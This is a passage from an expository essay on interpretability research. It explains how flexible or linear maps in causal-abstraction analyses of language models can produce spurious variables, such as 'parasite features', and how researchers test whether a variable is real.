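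In 37% of cases, adding the vector had no effect. In many others, it made the right city more likely but didn't change the output. Other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense, had fewer failures. Williams suggests that the models might work out the step from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland, but calls this extension of the findings speculative. The experiment shows that adding a vector can change the models' predictions, but not that the models measure the offset between two places.

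### Any algorithm for almost any network

The map between the network and the causal model can be too flexible, even though interventions seem to avoid the problem that a flexible probe can learn the answers by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this problem with the map to arguments like Putnam's that every physical system carries out every simple computation. They warn that loose rules for the map could lead us to see representations where there are none.

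One example involves two circuits with four inputs each. The first circuit compares inputs 1 and 2, compares inputs 3 and 4, and then checks whether the two results agree. The second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also compares inputs 1 and 2 but doesn't use the result.

A one-to-one recoding turns the second circuit into the first. It introduces a variable for whether the unused comparison agrees with the final answer, and this variable always equals the comparison of inputs 3 and 4. If we change the unused comparison but hold this variable fixed, the final answer must change, so the unused comparison appears to affect the answer.

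With no restriction on the map, even an absurd algorithm can pass. Suppose someone claims that the four-animal network first checks whether the animal is a bird. If the result is "bird", it answers yes for the eagle and the trout. If the result is "not a bird", it answers yes for the robin and the shark. This algorithm is right about all four animals, and it predicts that switching the result of the check will always reverse the answer.

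To make the network pass, we give each vector a code that records which animal it is and whether it is a bird. The real animals use four of the eight possible codes. The other four, such as "robin, not a bird", occur only after a swap, so we can map them to any vectors. We choose vectors that produce yes for "robin, not a bird" and "trout, bird", and no for "eagle, not a bird" and "shark, bird". Every swap now has the predicted result, although the network still only checks whether the first unit is above 1.

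Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. For any network and any algorithm, there is a map that makes every interchange intervention succeed, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always have different activation vectors, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
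4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption guarantees that the map can identify the input, and the third guarantees that it can always find a vector with the desired output. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

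The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The team therefore trained maps of different complexity on real networks. For the pair-comparison task, they used a small network with more than 99% accuracy. When the maps were limited to rotations and reflections, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. With flexible nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

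They also used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet flexible maps achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights.

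This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The random models couldn't choose the right name, so the ability to do so must have come largely from the map. The models contributed activation vectors that preserved the input and a way of turning vectors into names.

### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The largest Pythia model began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000, and the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's progress. The most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. The linear map's accuracy therefore seems to reflect something about the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. The linear map also sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task too.

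Allowing only linear maps also assumes something we might want to investigate, which is how the network encodes its concepts. A linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if we allow nonlinear maps, finding one that works may tell us little. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case. Those who have reason to expect a linear encoding can use a linear map, and the others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

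*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits linear maps further, defining a network's representations with linear maps that can't make any vector longer. It also notes that several maps between the same network and causal model can be valid, so finding one doesn't rule out a different explanation.

### When linear maps are misleading

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also make an unused distinction look as though it controls the output. In the four-animal network, for example, the answer depends only on the first unit, but suppose we claim that it depends on whether the animal is a fish. We describe each vector by two new coordinates: the second unit's value, and the first unit's value minus the second's. This linear map is invertible, so it loses no information.

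We now swap the second unit but keep the difference fixed. If we give the robin the trout's value, its second unit becomes 5. We must also set its first unit to 5 to keep the difference at 0, and the network outputs yes. If we give the shark the robin's value, its second unit becomes 0. We must then set its first unit to −2 to keep the difference at −2, and the network outputs no.

In all eight swaps between a bird and a fish, the answer is yes if the new value comes from the fish and no if it comes from the bird. The second unit has no effect on the answer, but our map used the difference between birds and fish to move the first unit. This makes it look as though the network classifies fish as top predators. Swaps within a group would expose the mistake, because the answer for the trout stays no when the trout receives the shark's value.

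Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists if the groups are far enough apart relative to the variation within each. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions, so preventing the map from stretching vectors doesn't remove the problem entirely.

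They tested this in Pythia-1B with a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". The maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activations and could then apply any invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. One of these two coordinates was supposed to represent gender, and swapping its value on new sentences strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

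The team found the same problem with a more plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. An earlier benchmark had suggested that language models might also have a "carry" variable, but rotations had failed to find one in Llama-3.1-8B. With the more flexible map, the team could take the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, insert it into 27 + 64, and change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

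Two further results weaken what looks like strong evidence that the model carries the one. First, when Sutter and colleagues removed both dimensions that the map had used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This doesn't completely rule out a role for the two dimensions, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Second, the same carry information could also change the sum by amounts other than ten, which we wouldn't expect of a real carry variable.

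### Distinguishing real variables from artefacts

Sutter and colleagues also moved activation vectors to many points on the plane formed by the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For gender and for carrying, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the perpendicular diagonal. The positions of the unmodified activations therefore didn't explain the outputs.

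The result was different for an actual rule of English, that plural subjects take plural verbs. The activations for singular sentences already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and those for plural sentences lay in the region that produced plural verbs. The direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. Together with the earlier study that erased information about number, this is good evidence that language models use grammatical number to choose verbs. It is stronger than the evidence for capital cities because the researchers also checked where the unchanged activations lay.

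Researchers disagree about how to interpret directions that a network doesn't normally use. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that arises when an intervention combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that does but is normally inactive. They argued that such an intervention doesn't reflect the network's own computation. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention can include those directions and still be valid. Parasite features are a broader problem because both directions can be active and useful for other tasks. For example, a model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she".

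Sutter and colleagues admit it is hard to define when two directions work independently, so their test with the plane supports a diagnosis but doesn't prove it. The test also works best when researchers already have some idea which concepts should be related, as they do for gender and verb number.

Testing a map on new examples helps show whether it generalises beyond its training data. In the experiments with nonlinear maps, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, apparently because the map had learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable. Geiger and colleagues, in their work on computational explanation, likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. Researchers have also adapted the control tasks developed for probes to check how much a map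 can learn by itself.

But parasite features can pass a test on new examples. The maps for gender and carrying worked on inputs they hadn't been trained on, because those inputs differed along the same directions. A convincing study should therefore report high accuracy on new swaps and also check whether the network performs worse without the supposed variable, and whether inputs that differ in the variable normally lead to different outputs.

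### Using a variable and having a concept

Even if the four-animal network uses its first unit to answer the question, the unit may not represent top predators. The words "eagle" and "shark" contain the letter "a", and "robin" and "trout" don't. A causal model that checks for this letter makes the same 16 predictions as the one that checks for top predators. To separate the two explanations, we need other animals, such as a lion, which is a top predator without an "a" in its name, or a hare, which has an "a" in its name but isn't a predator.

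A variable that worked for every animal could still be much narrower than the human concept. People who know what a top predator is also know that it eats other animals and that few animals eat it. The network might use its first unit only for this question and use something else to determine which of two animals would eat the other.

Finding that one variable has a causal role also doesn't show that the network uses the overall arrangement of its concepts. For example, moving the trout from (0,5) to (0,1) puts it closer to the robin than the eagle is, and the Spearman correlation with the human ratings falls from 0.943 to 0.371. But the trout's first unit is still 0, so the network gives the same answers as before, and all 16 swaps still succeed.

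To test whether a network uses distance, researchers would need a task that should depend on it, such as choosing the odd one out. They could move the eagle's vector closer to the shark's, keep its other known properties as constant as possible, and see whether the network became more likely to group the two together.
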